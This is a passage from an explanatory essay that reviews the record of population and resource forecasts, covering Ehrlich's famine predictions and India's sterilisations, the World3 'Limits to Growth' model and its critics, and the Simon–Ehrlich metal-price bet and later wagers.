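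The world would probably have avoided mass starvation even without the new varieties. In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated that, without the international breeding programmes, people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14 percent fewer calories each in 2000. Farmers would have ploughed more land and food would have cost more. There would have been much more hunger, but the average calorie supply would still have been above its 1968 level. Africa gained least from the new varieties, because breeders had concentrated on wheat and rice, while many African farmers grew millet, sorghum or cassava without irrigation.

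### Why women had fewer children

Larger harvests mattered more than falling birth rates in the 1970s, the decade for which Ehrlich predicted famine. If population had kept growing by 2.1 percent a year from 1968, it would have reached about 4.56 billion in 1980, only slightly more than the actual figure of about 4.45 billion. Falling birth rates matter much more over a longer period, since at the old growth rate there would now be about 12 billion people.

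Ehrlich expected rising death rates to end population growth, which he called a "death rate solution," unless governments brought births under control. Since 1968, the annual birth rate has fallen by 18 per thousand people and the death rate by 5. The fall in the death rate alone would have raised population growth from 2.1 to 2.6 percent a year, so falling births account for the whole slowdown.

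He had dismissed family planning because people in poor countries wanted large families, and he expected the "greatest baby boom of all time" there. He also thought American births would soon rise, but fertility fell from about 2.5 children per woman in 1968 to 1.7 in 1976. He accepted that birth rates were falling in Taiwan and South Korea, but thought it foolish to expect the same in the rest of Asia, or in Africa or Latin America. Women in Colombia and Costa Rica, two of his examples of runaway growth, now have fewer than 1.3 children on average.

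World fertility has fallen from about five children per woman to about 2.2. Better child survival directly explains part of this decline. In the mid-1960s about one child in six died before the age of five, so five births left just over four surviving children. Today about one in 27 dies, and parents who wanted as many survivors would need about 4.3 births. That difference of 0.7 births is roughly a quarter of the decline. Most of the rest happened because parents wanted fewer children or became able to have only as many as they wanted.

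Schooling is one reason birth rates fell. When Nigeria introduced free primary education in 1976, some regions built far more schools than others. Una Osili and Bridget Long used this difference to estimate that each extra year of schooling reduced the number of children a woman had before age 25 by about 0.25. Some of these women may have had the children later.

The best test of whether providing contraception lowers fertility comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers in about half the villages visited women at home and offered them free contraceptives. By 1996 fertility in those villages was about 15 percent lower than in the others, though it had fallen a great deal in both groups. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that differences in the number of children women want explain about nine tenths of the differences in fertility between countries.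 His critics reply that women may want fewer children partly because contraception has made small families possible.

Rising income also tends to reduce family size, but it can't be essential, because fertility in Bangladesh halved while the country was still very poor. Ideas about families can spread without much money. Ehrlich had proposed putting televisions in villages and mixing birth control messages into entertainment. Something similar later happened in Brazil, though no one planned it. The Globo network expanded into new areas with soap operas in which most heroines had one child or none, and researchers found that birth rates then fell in those areas, especially among poor women.

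The effect of government policy on birth rates is harder to judge. China's fertility fell from nearly six births per woman to under three during the 1970s, when officials pressed couples to marry late and have fewer children. The one-child policy began only in 1980, after most of the decline.

### Brown on fertilizer and Chinese grain

Brown made new forecasts of food scarcity in 1995, when the gains from the Green Revolution seemed to be ending. He argued that farmers had fed a growing population by using more fertilizer on each hectare, and that this substitution of fertilizer for land "came to a halt in 1990". World fertilizer use had fallen by about 15 percent since 1989, and he thought crops in the main farming countries could not use much more.

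Brown mentioned that most of the fall in fertilizer use was in the former Soviet Union, where farms had lost their subsidies, but he did not allow for this in his conclusion. Soviet farms used more than 25 million tonnes of fertilizer a year in the late 1980s, and by the mid-1990s farms in the same countries used about 5 million. This drop accounts for nearly all of the world's decline. World use has since risen to about 190 million tonnes a year, some 30 percent above the 1989 peak. Cereal yields have grown from about 2.8 to 4.2 tonnes per hectare since 1990.

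He was right that some countries had reached a limit on fertilizer. American farmers use about as much nitrogen now as they did in the early 1980s. But their maize yields have since risen from about 7 to 11 tonnes per hectare, because better varieties and more careful farming produce more grain from the same nitrogen.

Brown also expected China's grain harvest to shrink by at least a fifth by 2030. He reasoned that China would lose much of its grain land as it industrialised, as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had. The table's lower figure for grain use assumes that people would eat as they did in 1990, and the higher figure assumes that they would eat much more meat. The amounts are in millions of tonnes and exclude soybeans.

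| | 1990 | Brown's projection for 2030 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 329 | 263 | about 590 |
| Use | 335 | 479–641 | about 640 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 216–378 | about 50 |

Brown's higher forecast of China's grain use was almost exactly right. China has about 1.4 billion people rather than the 1.6 billion he expected, but they eat more meat than he assumed. His production forecast was less than half of the actual harvest, partly because China had far more farmland than its statistics showed. A 1996 census found about 130 million hectares, compared with the official total of 95 million. Yields per hectare were therefore lower than Brown thought, and farmers had more room to raise them.

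Brown's forecast looks better if soybeans are counted as grain, as Chinese officials do. China imports more than 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mainly for animal feed. Including them brings its total grain imports to about 155 million tonnes, nearly three quarters of the lower of Brown's projected shortfalls. But he thought no one could supply grain on that scale and that prices would rise far above familiar levels. Instead, Brazil greatly expanded its soybean fields, and inflation-adjusted wheat and maize prices were about a quarter lower in 2024 than in 1995.

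### Whether the warnings helped or came too early

The books of 1967 and 1968 are unlikely to have prevented the famines, although defenders of these forecasts often credit the warnings with doing so. Borlaug had begun his work in Mexico in 1944, and India had imported 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966. Earlier warnings are more likely to have helped. Ehrlich mentions that the Indian government had predicted in 1959 that a serious food gap would open by 1965–66. Brown may also have had some influence, since China adopted a target of 95 percent self-sufficiency in grain in 1996, soon after he published his forecast.

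Another defence is that the famines were only postponed. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) recounts that Borlaug, in his 1970 Nobel lecture, called the Green Revolution a temporary success and said population growth must also slow. Borlaug thought the new crops could provide enough food for about three decades. Fertility did fall in that time, to about 2.7 children per woman by 2000. In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, Paul Ehrlich admitted that the Green Revolution had been "more successful than we expected". A year or so later he nonetheless called his book "way too optimistic", because of climate change and pollution. That may prove true of the environment, but it is a different forecast from mass starvation in the 1970s.

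The strongest evidence that famine was only postponed is the depletion of groundwater in Punjab, India's main grain state. Brown reported in 1995 that water tables were falling in much of the state, and they still are. Farmers there pump out about one and a half times as much water each year as rain and rivers put back, partly because the state gives them free electricity. Some of the present harvest therefore depends on water that will run out. Farmers will eventually have to cut pumping by about a third, which they could do by growing less rice. Punjab grows about a tenth of India's rice and a sixth of its wheat, so losing part of its harvest would be serious but would not undo the Green Revolution.

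### Sterilisation in India and the dispute after Ehrlich's death

At the end of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich asked what would happen if he was wrong. He answered that people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts", but he did not consider how those efforts might harm people.

An Indian minister had proposed the compulsory sterilisation of men with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have sent doctors, vehicles and helicopters and pressed India to go ahead. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he wrote. He also saw "no rational choice" but to adopt some form of the Paddocks' triage.

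In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, and her government soon began a mass sterilisation campaign. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) reports that doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976–77 and that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, and sterilisations fell to under a million the following year.

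The campaign had little effect on population. If each couple would otherwise have had one or two more children, it prevented between 8 and 17 million births, fewer than India had in nine months at the time. Indian fertility has since fallen from about five children per woman to 1.9, mostly without open force, though state programmes long continued to set targets and pay people to be sterilised.

How much blame Ehrlich deserves is disputed. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says his book triggered "a wave of repression around the world". "Triggered" is too strong for India, which had had a birth control programme since 1951 and whose officials had proposed compulsion before he did. But he was a famous scientist who publicly argued that force was justified, mainly because of his forecast.

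The argument resumed when Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) praised his research on butterflies and the evolution of plants and insects. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026), in *Nature*, credited his book *The Population Bomb* with helping women to obtain contraception and abortion, but also linked it to India's sterilisations and China's one-child policy. The link to China is doubtful, because the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced that policy largely to Chinese missile scientists who had met European population modellers.

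Dorling also argued that Ehrlich's best-known equation shows population to be irrelevant to environmental impact. In the equation, impact equals population times consumption per person times a factor for technology. Since the first two multiply to give total consumption, Dorling wrote, impact has "nothing to do with population numbers". This does not follow, because twice as many people with the same habits consume twice as much.

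On 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas complained that the tribute gave his most influential book a single paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. The complaint is fair, since the death rate Ehrlich expected to rise has fallen by more than a third. But in 1968 he correctly named the new wheat and rice as the best hope of reducing famine, so he was not wrong about everything, as Demsas's title claims he was.

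## The Limits to Growth model and the dispute over its record

Ehrlich and the Paddocks forecast famine from population and harvests alone. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the report to the Club of Rome that contained the table of mineral lifetimes, relied mainly on a computer model, World3, that also included industry, natural resources and pollution. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens developed World3 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from a simpler model by the engineer Jay Forrester. When they removed one limit to growth in the model, growth continued until it reached another.

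### How World3 works

World3 calculates the state of the world step by step from 1900 to 2100. It treats the world as one country, with one average population, one general non-renewable resource and one class of long-lasting pollutants. Population and industry drive the growth. People have children who later have children of their own, and factories make machines that go into more factories. The other main links are:

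- More people means less food for each, and hunger raises the death rate.
- Industry supplies farms with machinery and fertiliser, which raise harvests.
- Industry uses up resources, and what remains takes more capital to extract.
- Industry and farming release pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests.
- As industrial output per person rises, couples come to want fewer children, but this can take a generation or two.

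In Verhulst's logistic equation, crowding slows growth at once, so the population approaches its maximum smoothly, but in World3 many effects arrive late. If emissions of a poison grow by 5 percent a year and the harm appears after 20 years, people will be emitting more than two and a half times as much by the time they notice it. Population can likewise keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children. Growth can therefore pass a limit before anything stops it, which modellers call overshoot. Overshoot can also lower the limit, for example when farmers desperate for food let their soil erode.

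### The standard run

Meadows and her colleagues called their basic scenario the standard run. It assumes that people and institutions keep behaving as they had since 1900, and that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use.

The collapse starts in industry. In the model's equations, three dollars of industrial capital produce one dollar of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average. Extracting resources takes 5 percent of this capital while at least 60 percent of the original resources remain, but the share rises steeply once less than that is left. The table shows how this affects growth if industry reinvests 37 percent of its output.

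| Resources left | Share of capital needed to extract them | Yearly growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.0% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.4% |

With 40 percent of the resources left, for example, 300 dollars of capital produce 80 dollars of output instead of 100. About 30 dollars go into new machines while 21 dollars' worth of machines wear out, so industry still grows. With 30 percent left, industry can no longer replace the machines that wear out.

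The change comes quickly because resource use has been growing exponentially. If use grows by 4 percent a year from 1970, the stock falls to 60 percent of its original size in about 2009 and to 30 percent in about 2022. After taking more than a century to use the first 40 percent, industry uses the next 30 percent in 13 years.

As industry shrinks, farms lose fertiliser and machinery, and health services decline. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then hunger and poor medical care push up the death rate.

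### Twice the resources, and other remedies

The obvious objection was that the world might have more resources than the model assumed. At 4 percent growth, doubling the stock postpones the 30 percent mark by only about 17 years. In the model, industry doesn't reach even this later mark. It grows larger than in the standard run and releases pollution faster than the environment can absorb it, so deaths rise abruptly and harvests fall.

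The pollution limit in this run is much less certain than the arithmetic of resource use. Meadows and her colleagues had hardly any data on how worldwide pollution affects life expectancy, so they guessed that ten times the pollution of 1970 would have almost no effect and that a hundred times as much would have a great one. They reported that the model still overshot and collapsed when they tried other curves, though such changes can alter the date of the collapse.

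They then added one remedy after another, starting in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also, a quarter of the resource use per unit of output | Pollution |
| Also, a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| Also, twice the harvest per hectare | Pollution |
| Also, perfect birth control | Food, resources and pollution together |

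Growth ended before 2100 in all of these runs. The simulated world avoided collapse only when the researchers also stopped the growth of population and industrial capital. A less strict version of these limits, in which couples wanted two children and industrial output per person stayed near its 1975 level, worked if it began in 1975 but not if it began in 2000.

### What the book predicted

Critics have often said that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990 or 2000. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, traces this charge to a 1972 review by Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross, and notes that the United Nations Environment Programme was still repeating it in 2002. World3, the book's model, did not predict this. In its standard run, collapse comes in the twenty-first century, and about 95 percent of the original resources remain in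 1970. The early dates came from the book's table of mineral lifetimes, which World3 did not use.

Meadows and her colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will fall, without knowing how high it will go. But they also wrote that, with "no major change in the present system", growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This conditional forecast has a deadline of 2072 and can still come true, but its condition is vague. If growth continues until 2072, a defender could always attribute that to some major change in the system.

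The World3 modellers made a weaker claim about the harm. They trusted the model only up to the point where growth ends, because they were sure people would change their behaviour once living standards began to fall. By their own account, the model could be used to warn of a turning point but not to show how bad the decline would be.

Three of the four published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. They expected collapse "within another few decades" if the world did not change course. In *Lethal Model 2*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (1992) examined the computer program and found only seven changes, including lower birth rates and less resource use per unit of output. In the new basic scenario, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 percent over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaked around 2010 and then shrank by about 4 percent a year, while population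 peaked around 2035.

The food forecast has failed badly. Food per person is now about a tenth higher than in 1994. The scenario also showed industrial output per person more than 40 percent below its peak by 2024, but it has grown by at least a fifth since 2010. The 1992 food peak also contradicts Herrington's statement that the turning points in all the books' graphs lie beyond 2000. The scenario came with a warning not to take exact dates seriously, but a food peak that has still not occurred after 30 years is more than a small error in timing. The scenario assumed that world society would continue on its historical path without major policy change, which is roughly what happened.

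### Population, technology and prices

Nordhaus had first attacked this kind of model in a 1973 paper, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". The paper criticized Forrester's model, though Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the 1972 book, says the attack broadly included World3. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Nordhaus said that both models made population grow faster as people became richer, when almost every study had found the opposite. He said that correcting this in a simplified version of Forrester's model gave completely different results.

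Nordhaus was wrong about World3, in which rising industrial output makes people want fewer children. In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that he had also misread the earlier model. They said he had varied only income, although food, crowding and pollution also affected population in the model.

Nordhaus's objection about technology was much stronger. He pointed out that output per unit of labour, capital, land and resources had grown by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century, and that the models left this out. World3 does include better technology, but mostly as one-time improvements. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter of its former level and output grows by 4 percent a year, total pollution is back to where it started in 35 years. The economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker told Congress in 1973 that the model let population, capital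 and pollution grow exponentially but allowed technology to improve only in jumps.

In his 1992 paper Nordhaus built a small growth model of his own, a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.2, and resources and land 0.1 each. If land is fixed and capital grows in step with output, income per person grows at a yearly rate of

(*h* − 0.2*n* − 0.1*m*) / 0.8,

where *h* is the rate of technical progress, *n* is population growth and *m* is the rate at which resource use falls. With population growing by 2 percent a year and resource use falling by 1 percent, technology has to improve by only half a percent a year to keep income from falling. It had been improving at least three times as fast.

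Growth is much harder to sustain in World3 than in Nordhaus's model because the two treat substitution differently. In World3, each unit of output at a given level of income needs a fixed amount of the resource. If output grows by 4 percent a year, a stock that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use can last for ever only if use per unit of output keeps falling by about 4.4 percent a year. In Nordhaus's model, labour and machines can replace resources with an elasticity of 1, though he acknowledged that with a lower elasticity the scarcest input would gradually come to dominate production.

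The other main complaint was that the model lacked a price mechanism. Nordhaus compared the people in Forrester's model to lemmings, because nobody economised or recycled as resources ran out. Robert Solow argued that scarcity would raise prices and that pollution would lead to regulation and taxes. The 1972 book mentioned rising resource prices, and mining does become more expensive in its model, but the higher cost only takes capital from the rest of industry. It doesn't lead anyone to look for a substitute, whereas real feed companies turned to soy when fishmeal became expensive.

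The complaint about prices applies less to the run with doubled resources, because polluters often pay nothing for the damage they do. Nordhaus said in the same interview that prices could not be relied on to keep air and water clean. By 1992 he thought that failure to control pollution was more likely to limit growth than shortages of materials were. Herrington adds that taxes still do not cover the social cost of pollution, and that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.4 percent of world output when they include the damage those fuels cause.

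### Whether small changes reverse the result

A group at the University of Sussex, including Sam Cole and Christopher Freeman, published a long critique in 1973. They thought the assumptions were too pessimistic and found the results very sensitive to a few of them. When they replaced the single jumps in technology with steady improvement, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Robert Boyd, a biologist, had made a similar change to Forrester's model in 1972 and got rising living standards instead of a collapse. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated its value as a guide to policy.

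The World3 team replied that the Sussex group had offered no rival model and had never specified which technical and social changes would let growth continue. They also argued that the pattern of feedback mattered more than the exact numbers, and there is some support for this. Later critics showed that small changes in a few numbers could greatly alter a run. The Australian physicist Graham Turner repeated their tests and got the same results, but the model still overshot and collapsed. Continuous technical progress differs from these changes because it raises the limits every year instead of moving them once. So collapse is a robust result of World3 only if one accepts its treatment of technology, which the critics disputed.

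Nordhaus was less convincing about the sequel's proposals. It suggested a stable world with industrial output of 350 dollars per person. He took this to mean total income and compared it to life in Somalia or Chad, but in the 1972 book American industrial output was less than half of income. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure meant consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus calculated that even on that reading, income would be about 1,900 dollars at 1990 prices, which was less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, although the sequel had promised European comfort.

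### Comparisons with later data

Dennis Meadows defended the model's numbers by saying that they matched the trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing (1976). Later supporters extended the comparison. Charles Hall and John Day wrote in American Scientist (2009) that the model's values for 2008 were very close to the actual ones. In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data and found each time that the standard run fitted best. He did not test the run with doubled resources.

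Herrington, who then worked at the accounting firm KPMG, compared ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. One measure of fit was the normalised root mean square difference:

√(average of (model − data)²) / average of data.

A value of 0.2 means the model typically misses by 20 percent of the average. She also compared the latest values and how fast they had changed over five years. The table shows how far the model was above or below the latest data, which are mostly from 2015 to 2020. Industrial output has two figures because she used two data sets for it.

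| | Standard run | Twice the resources | Rapid technical progress | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Industrial output per person | −11%, +3% | −7%, +13% | −6%, +13% | −9%, +2% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Number of variables (of 10) with the closest fit, including ties | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
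| What happens later | Collapse | Collapse | Moderate decline | No collapse |

Herrington concluded that the world was closest to the scenarios with doubled resources and rapid technical progress, and that growth would stop within a decade or so in both. But the four scenarios, which lead to very different futures, mostly differ by only a few percentage points. She acknowledged that another year of data could change which one fits best.

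The rates of change are more informative, and they show a downturn beginning in the standard run that had not appeared in the data. Food per person had begun to fall in all four scenarios, while in reality it was rising. In the standard run, it was falling more than twice as fast as it actually rose, and industrial output per person had practically stopped growing.

Pollution is hard to compare with the model's projections. One of Herrington's measures was how far carbon dioxide in the air had risen above its 1900 level. That increase is now about four and a half times what it was in 1970. On the curve that Meadows and her colleagues guessed, this would hardly affect life expectancy. But the curve was meant for poisons such as lead and mercury, and carbon dioxide does its damage by changing the climate.

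Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series covering up to 50 years. The recalibrated model's average error was 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the standard run and 0.35 for the run with doubled resources. It shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short, although the researchers warn that the timing is unreliable.

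The improvement was uneven, with errors falling for industrial output, pollution and services but rising for food, resources and human welfare. For food, the researchers compared yearly growth rates and found an error of 1.11, which means the model was typically off by more than the average growth rate. If growth had been steady, a forecast of no growth would have had an error of 1.

Some of the fitted numbers are also impossible or doubtful. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent. The largest change the paper reports is an increase in the life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15.2. But if capital lasted two years, half of it would wear out each year, and industry could not replace it even by reinvesting all its output. The usual value in World3 is 14 years, so the real change was probably small.

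Nebel and colleagues saw early signs of the turning point in a falling welfare index after 2019 and a higher death rate in 2020. Both changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and both figures have since recovered. World industrial output was still growing in 2025. *Limits to Growth Update*, a netzero2050 newsletter, reports a newer evaluation that found the 1972 analysis was right about the direction of the changes but showed them happening too early and too abruptly.

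### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Data from the growth phase can test whether World3 describes growth correctly, but they provide almost no evidence of how large the resource stock is. The size of the stock affects the rest of the model's economy only through the cost of extraction, which stays the same until 40 percent of the stock is gone. Two versions of the model, one with twice the resources of the other, therefore give identical figures for population, food and industry until the smaller stock reaches that point. When Nebel and colleagues started their search from a doubled stock, it ended at a figure between the original and doubled stocks and fitted the data slightly better.

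The most useful measurement would be the share of industrial capital used to extract fuels and metals, which neither Herrington nor Nebel and colleagues included. If the standard run is right, this share should climb from about 5 percent to 20 and then 50 percent within little more than a decade. Industrial output per person should then fall for longer than a recession lasts, because investment no longer replaces worn-out equipment. Food per person should fall soon afterwards as farms lose fertiliser and machinery. If pollution is the limit instead, environmental damage should reduce harvests and raise deaths while fuels and metals are still cheap to extract.

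The collapse in the model would show up as higher death rates among people of the same age, especially children. A falling world population would not be enough to confirm the model, because low birth rates could cause it without any shortage. A rising overall death rate would not be enough either, because more people die each year in an ageing population even if everyone lives longer.

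## Testing the record: prices, wagers and selection

World3 has no price mechanism, but most economists look first at prices to judge whether a resource is becoming scarce. The price of copper, for example, tends to rise when poorer ore makes mining more expensive or when owners expect a shortage and hold some ore back, and to fall when buyers find a substitute. Economists use the real price, adjusted for general inflation, because otherwise almost everything would seem to be getting scarcer.

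### Hotelling's rule and actual prices

Hotelling's rule that the profit per tonne should grow at the rate of interest can be written as a formula. If *p* is the market price, *c* the cost of extracting another tonne and *r* the interest rate, then after *t* years

*p*ₜ − *c*ₜ = (*p*₀ − *c*₀)(1 + *r*)^*t*.

The net price is *p* − *c*. The market price also includes the cost of extraction, so it can fall for decades even if the rule holds exactly. Suppose a tonne of metal sells for 100 dollars, of which 90 is extraction cost and 10 is net price. Better machinery cuts the extraction cost by 2 percent a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent.

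| Year | Cost | Profit | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| 20 | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 30 | 49 | 43 | 92 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 111 |
| 50 | 33 | 115 | 147 |

In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade found that U-shaped curves fitted the past prices of most major metals and fuels, which suggested that the long fall in prices was over. Metal prices then fell for most of the next two decades.

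The rule is hard to test because mining companies rarely publish the cost of their last tonne. In 1991, Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith estimated this cost for Canadian metal mines and rejected the rule. Likely reasons include uncertainty about how much ore is left and the difficulty of speeding up or slowing down a mine once it is built. Owners who fear that the government will seize their mine also have good reason to dig faster than the rule implies. Cartels, wars and recessions move prices by far more than a few percent a year, so a flat or rising price does not prove whether a resource is plentiful or running out.

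### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that when a material's price rose, people's responses would eventually make it cheaper than before the rise. Paul Ehrlich had said in 1969 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon challenged him in the journal *Social Science Quarterly* to bet on raw material prices instead, and let him choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

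Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, all of which had become more expensive between 1950 and 1975. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the real price of the basket was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the increase, and if it was lower, they would pay him the decrease. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

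The real price of the metals fell by 36 percent, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, a study by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy. Many readers wrongly take the cheque to mean that the fall was 57.6 percent. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent, so the original 1,000 dollars was equivalent to about 1,580 dollars in 1990, and the cheque was 36 percent of that. The basket still cost about 1,000 dollars, so the bet would have been nearly a draw without the adjustment for inflation.

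The usual figures for the separate metals average 38 percent, slightly more than the cheque implies.

| Metal | Change in real price | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Tin | −72% | End of price support, new mines in Brazil, aluminium and plastic packaging |
| Tungsten | −57% | Chinese exports, ceramic cutting tools, fluorescent lamps |
| Chromium | −40% | Weak demand for steel early in the decade |
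| Copper | −18% | Recession, glass fibre and satellites in telecommunications |
| Nickel | −4% | Recession, largely offset by a boom in stainless steel in the late 1980s |

Tin and tungsten accounted for about two thirds of Ehrlich's loss. Tin had become expensive in the 1970s, and Simon's mechanism worked: packagers switched to other materials, and Brazil went from a minor producer to about a quarter of world supply. But the International Tin Council, a group of governments that bought tin to keep its price up, had much to do with when and how fast the price fell. The council ran out of money in October 1985, and the price dropped from $5.50 to $2.50 a pound in five months.

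The results for chromium and nickel were less secure. According to the yearly averages in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), both metals were only slightly cheaper in 1990 than in 1980, and both would have been more expensive if the bet had ended a year earlier.

Donella Meadows, who had worked on World3, described the dispute over what the result meant. Some people credited new ore deposits and substitutes. Others pointed to a stagnant economy and cheap oil, and expected metal prices to recover. A more basic objection was that prices have "almost nothing to do with physical scarcity" until a resource is nearly exhausted. This is too strong for metals, because people can store them. A dealer who expected copper to be scarce in ten years could buy it now and push up today's price. But dealers can be as wrong about the future as anyone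 else, so prices can still fail to reflect future scarcity.

### The same bet in other decades

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the time, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side. Pooley and Tupy used nearly the same method for 1900 to 2019, but instead of adjusting the price of the metals for inflation, they divided it by the hourly pay of American manual workers. This measures how long those workers had to work to buy the metals.

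| | Number of bets | Won by Ehrlich | Won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| HumanProgress, 10 years | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, without war years | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

The last row needs the most caution. The original contract was void if the United States was at war in late September 1990, so Pooley and Tupy left out war years. They counted the War on Terror as a war, which removed much of the period when Chinese demand made metals expensive. Pricing metals in hours of work is reasonable, but it measures something other than their real price. American wages rose much faster than other prices during the century, so a metal whose real price never changed would still have taken less work to buy. By their figures, the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold between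 1900 and 2019. American consumer prices rose by about as much.

The 99 bets also overlap, so they provide less evidence than 99 independent bets would. The decades starting in 1980 and 1981, for example, share nine years, and the whole record contains only about ten separate decades. Winning about six of ten is unremarkable, since ten coin tosses produce at least six heads 38 percent of the time.

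The terms of the bet also favoured Ehrlich slightly. If one metal doubles in price while another halves, 200 dollars' worth of each becomes worth 500 dollars in total, a gain of 25 percent, even if both prices later return to where they started and show no long-term trend. Because a metal's price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, a basket of volatile metals tends to gain value for its holder. This may be why Ehrlich does better in the study by Kiel and colleagues than at Our World in Data, where Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately by decade and found that the two men would each have won about half the time.

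In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski asked what Ehrlich could have done with the information he had in 1980. They concluded that with carefully chosen metals and amounts, he should have won more often than not.

So Simon was lucky with the dates of the bet. But Ehrlich had expected growing populations to make materials much more expensive, and he would have won only six decades in ten, by a modest margin. A ten-year bet on five metals could not have settled the argument, whoever won, because a metal that became 1 percent more expensive every year would rise in price by only about 10 percent in a decade, and an ordinary recession could hide that increase.

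### Later bets on timber, oil and the environment

Simon lost a smaller bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a professor of forestry, 1,000 dollars that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would fall over five years. The price rose, and Simon paid in 1997, before the five years were up.

The best-known bet on oil began in August 2005, when a barrel cost about 65 dollars. Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker who thought Saudi output was about to decline, bet the journalist John Tierney 5,000 dollars that oil would average at least 200 dollars in 2010, at 2005 prices. Julian Simon had died in 1998, and his widow Rita took half of Tierney's side. Tierney recounts in *Economic Optimism?* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2010) that oil reached 145 dollars in the summer of 2008 and fell below 50 after the financial crisis. The average for 2010 was just under 80 dollars, or about 71 at 2005 prices.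 Simmons would have won only if oil had cost 52,831 dollars a barrel on the last day of the year, according to *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (Scientific American, 2010).

Simmons lost because he had predicted that the price would triple. The real price rose by about 9 percent, so he would have won on the terms of the 1980 bet. The economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi, an optimist, did lose on those terms. In 2000 he bet South that the inflation-adjusted price of oil would fall from 30 to 25 dollars by 2010, and he had to pay when oil cost 81.

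Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* pointed out in 2005 that 5,000 dollars was probably not much money to Simmons. Anyone who really expected oil to reach 200 dollars could have bet millions on it in the financial markets. A small public wager usefully makes a forecaster state a number and a date, but it is weak evidence of the forecaster's confidence.

Simon had offered to repeat his bet with Ehrlich for 20,000 dollars. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen different bets of 1,000 dollars each, on trends they expected to get worse over about ten years:

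- Climate and air: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone in the air, and higher emissions of sulphur dioxide in Asia.
- Food and land: less fertile cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person, and less firewood per person in developing countries.
- Nature: less untouched tropical forest and fewer species.
- People: more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

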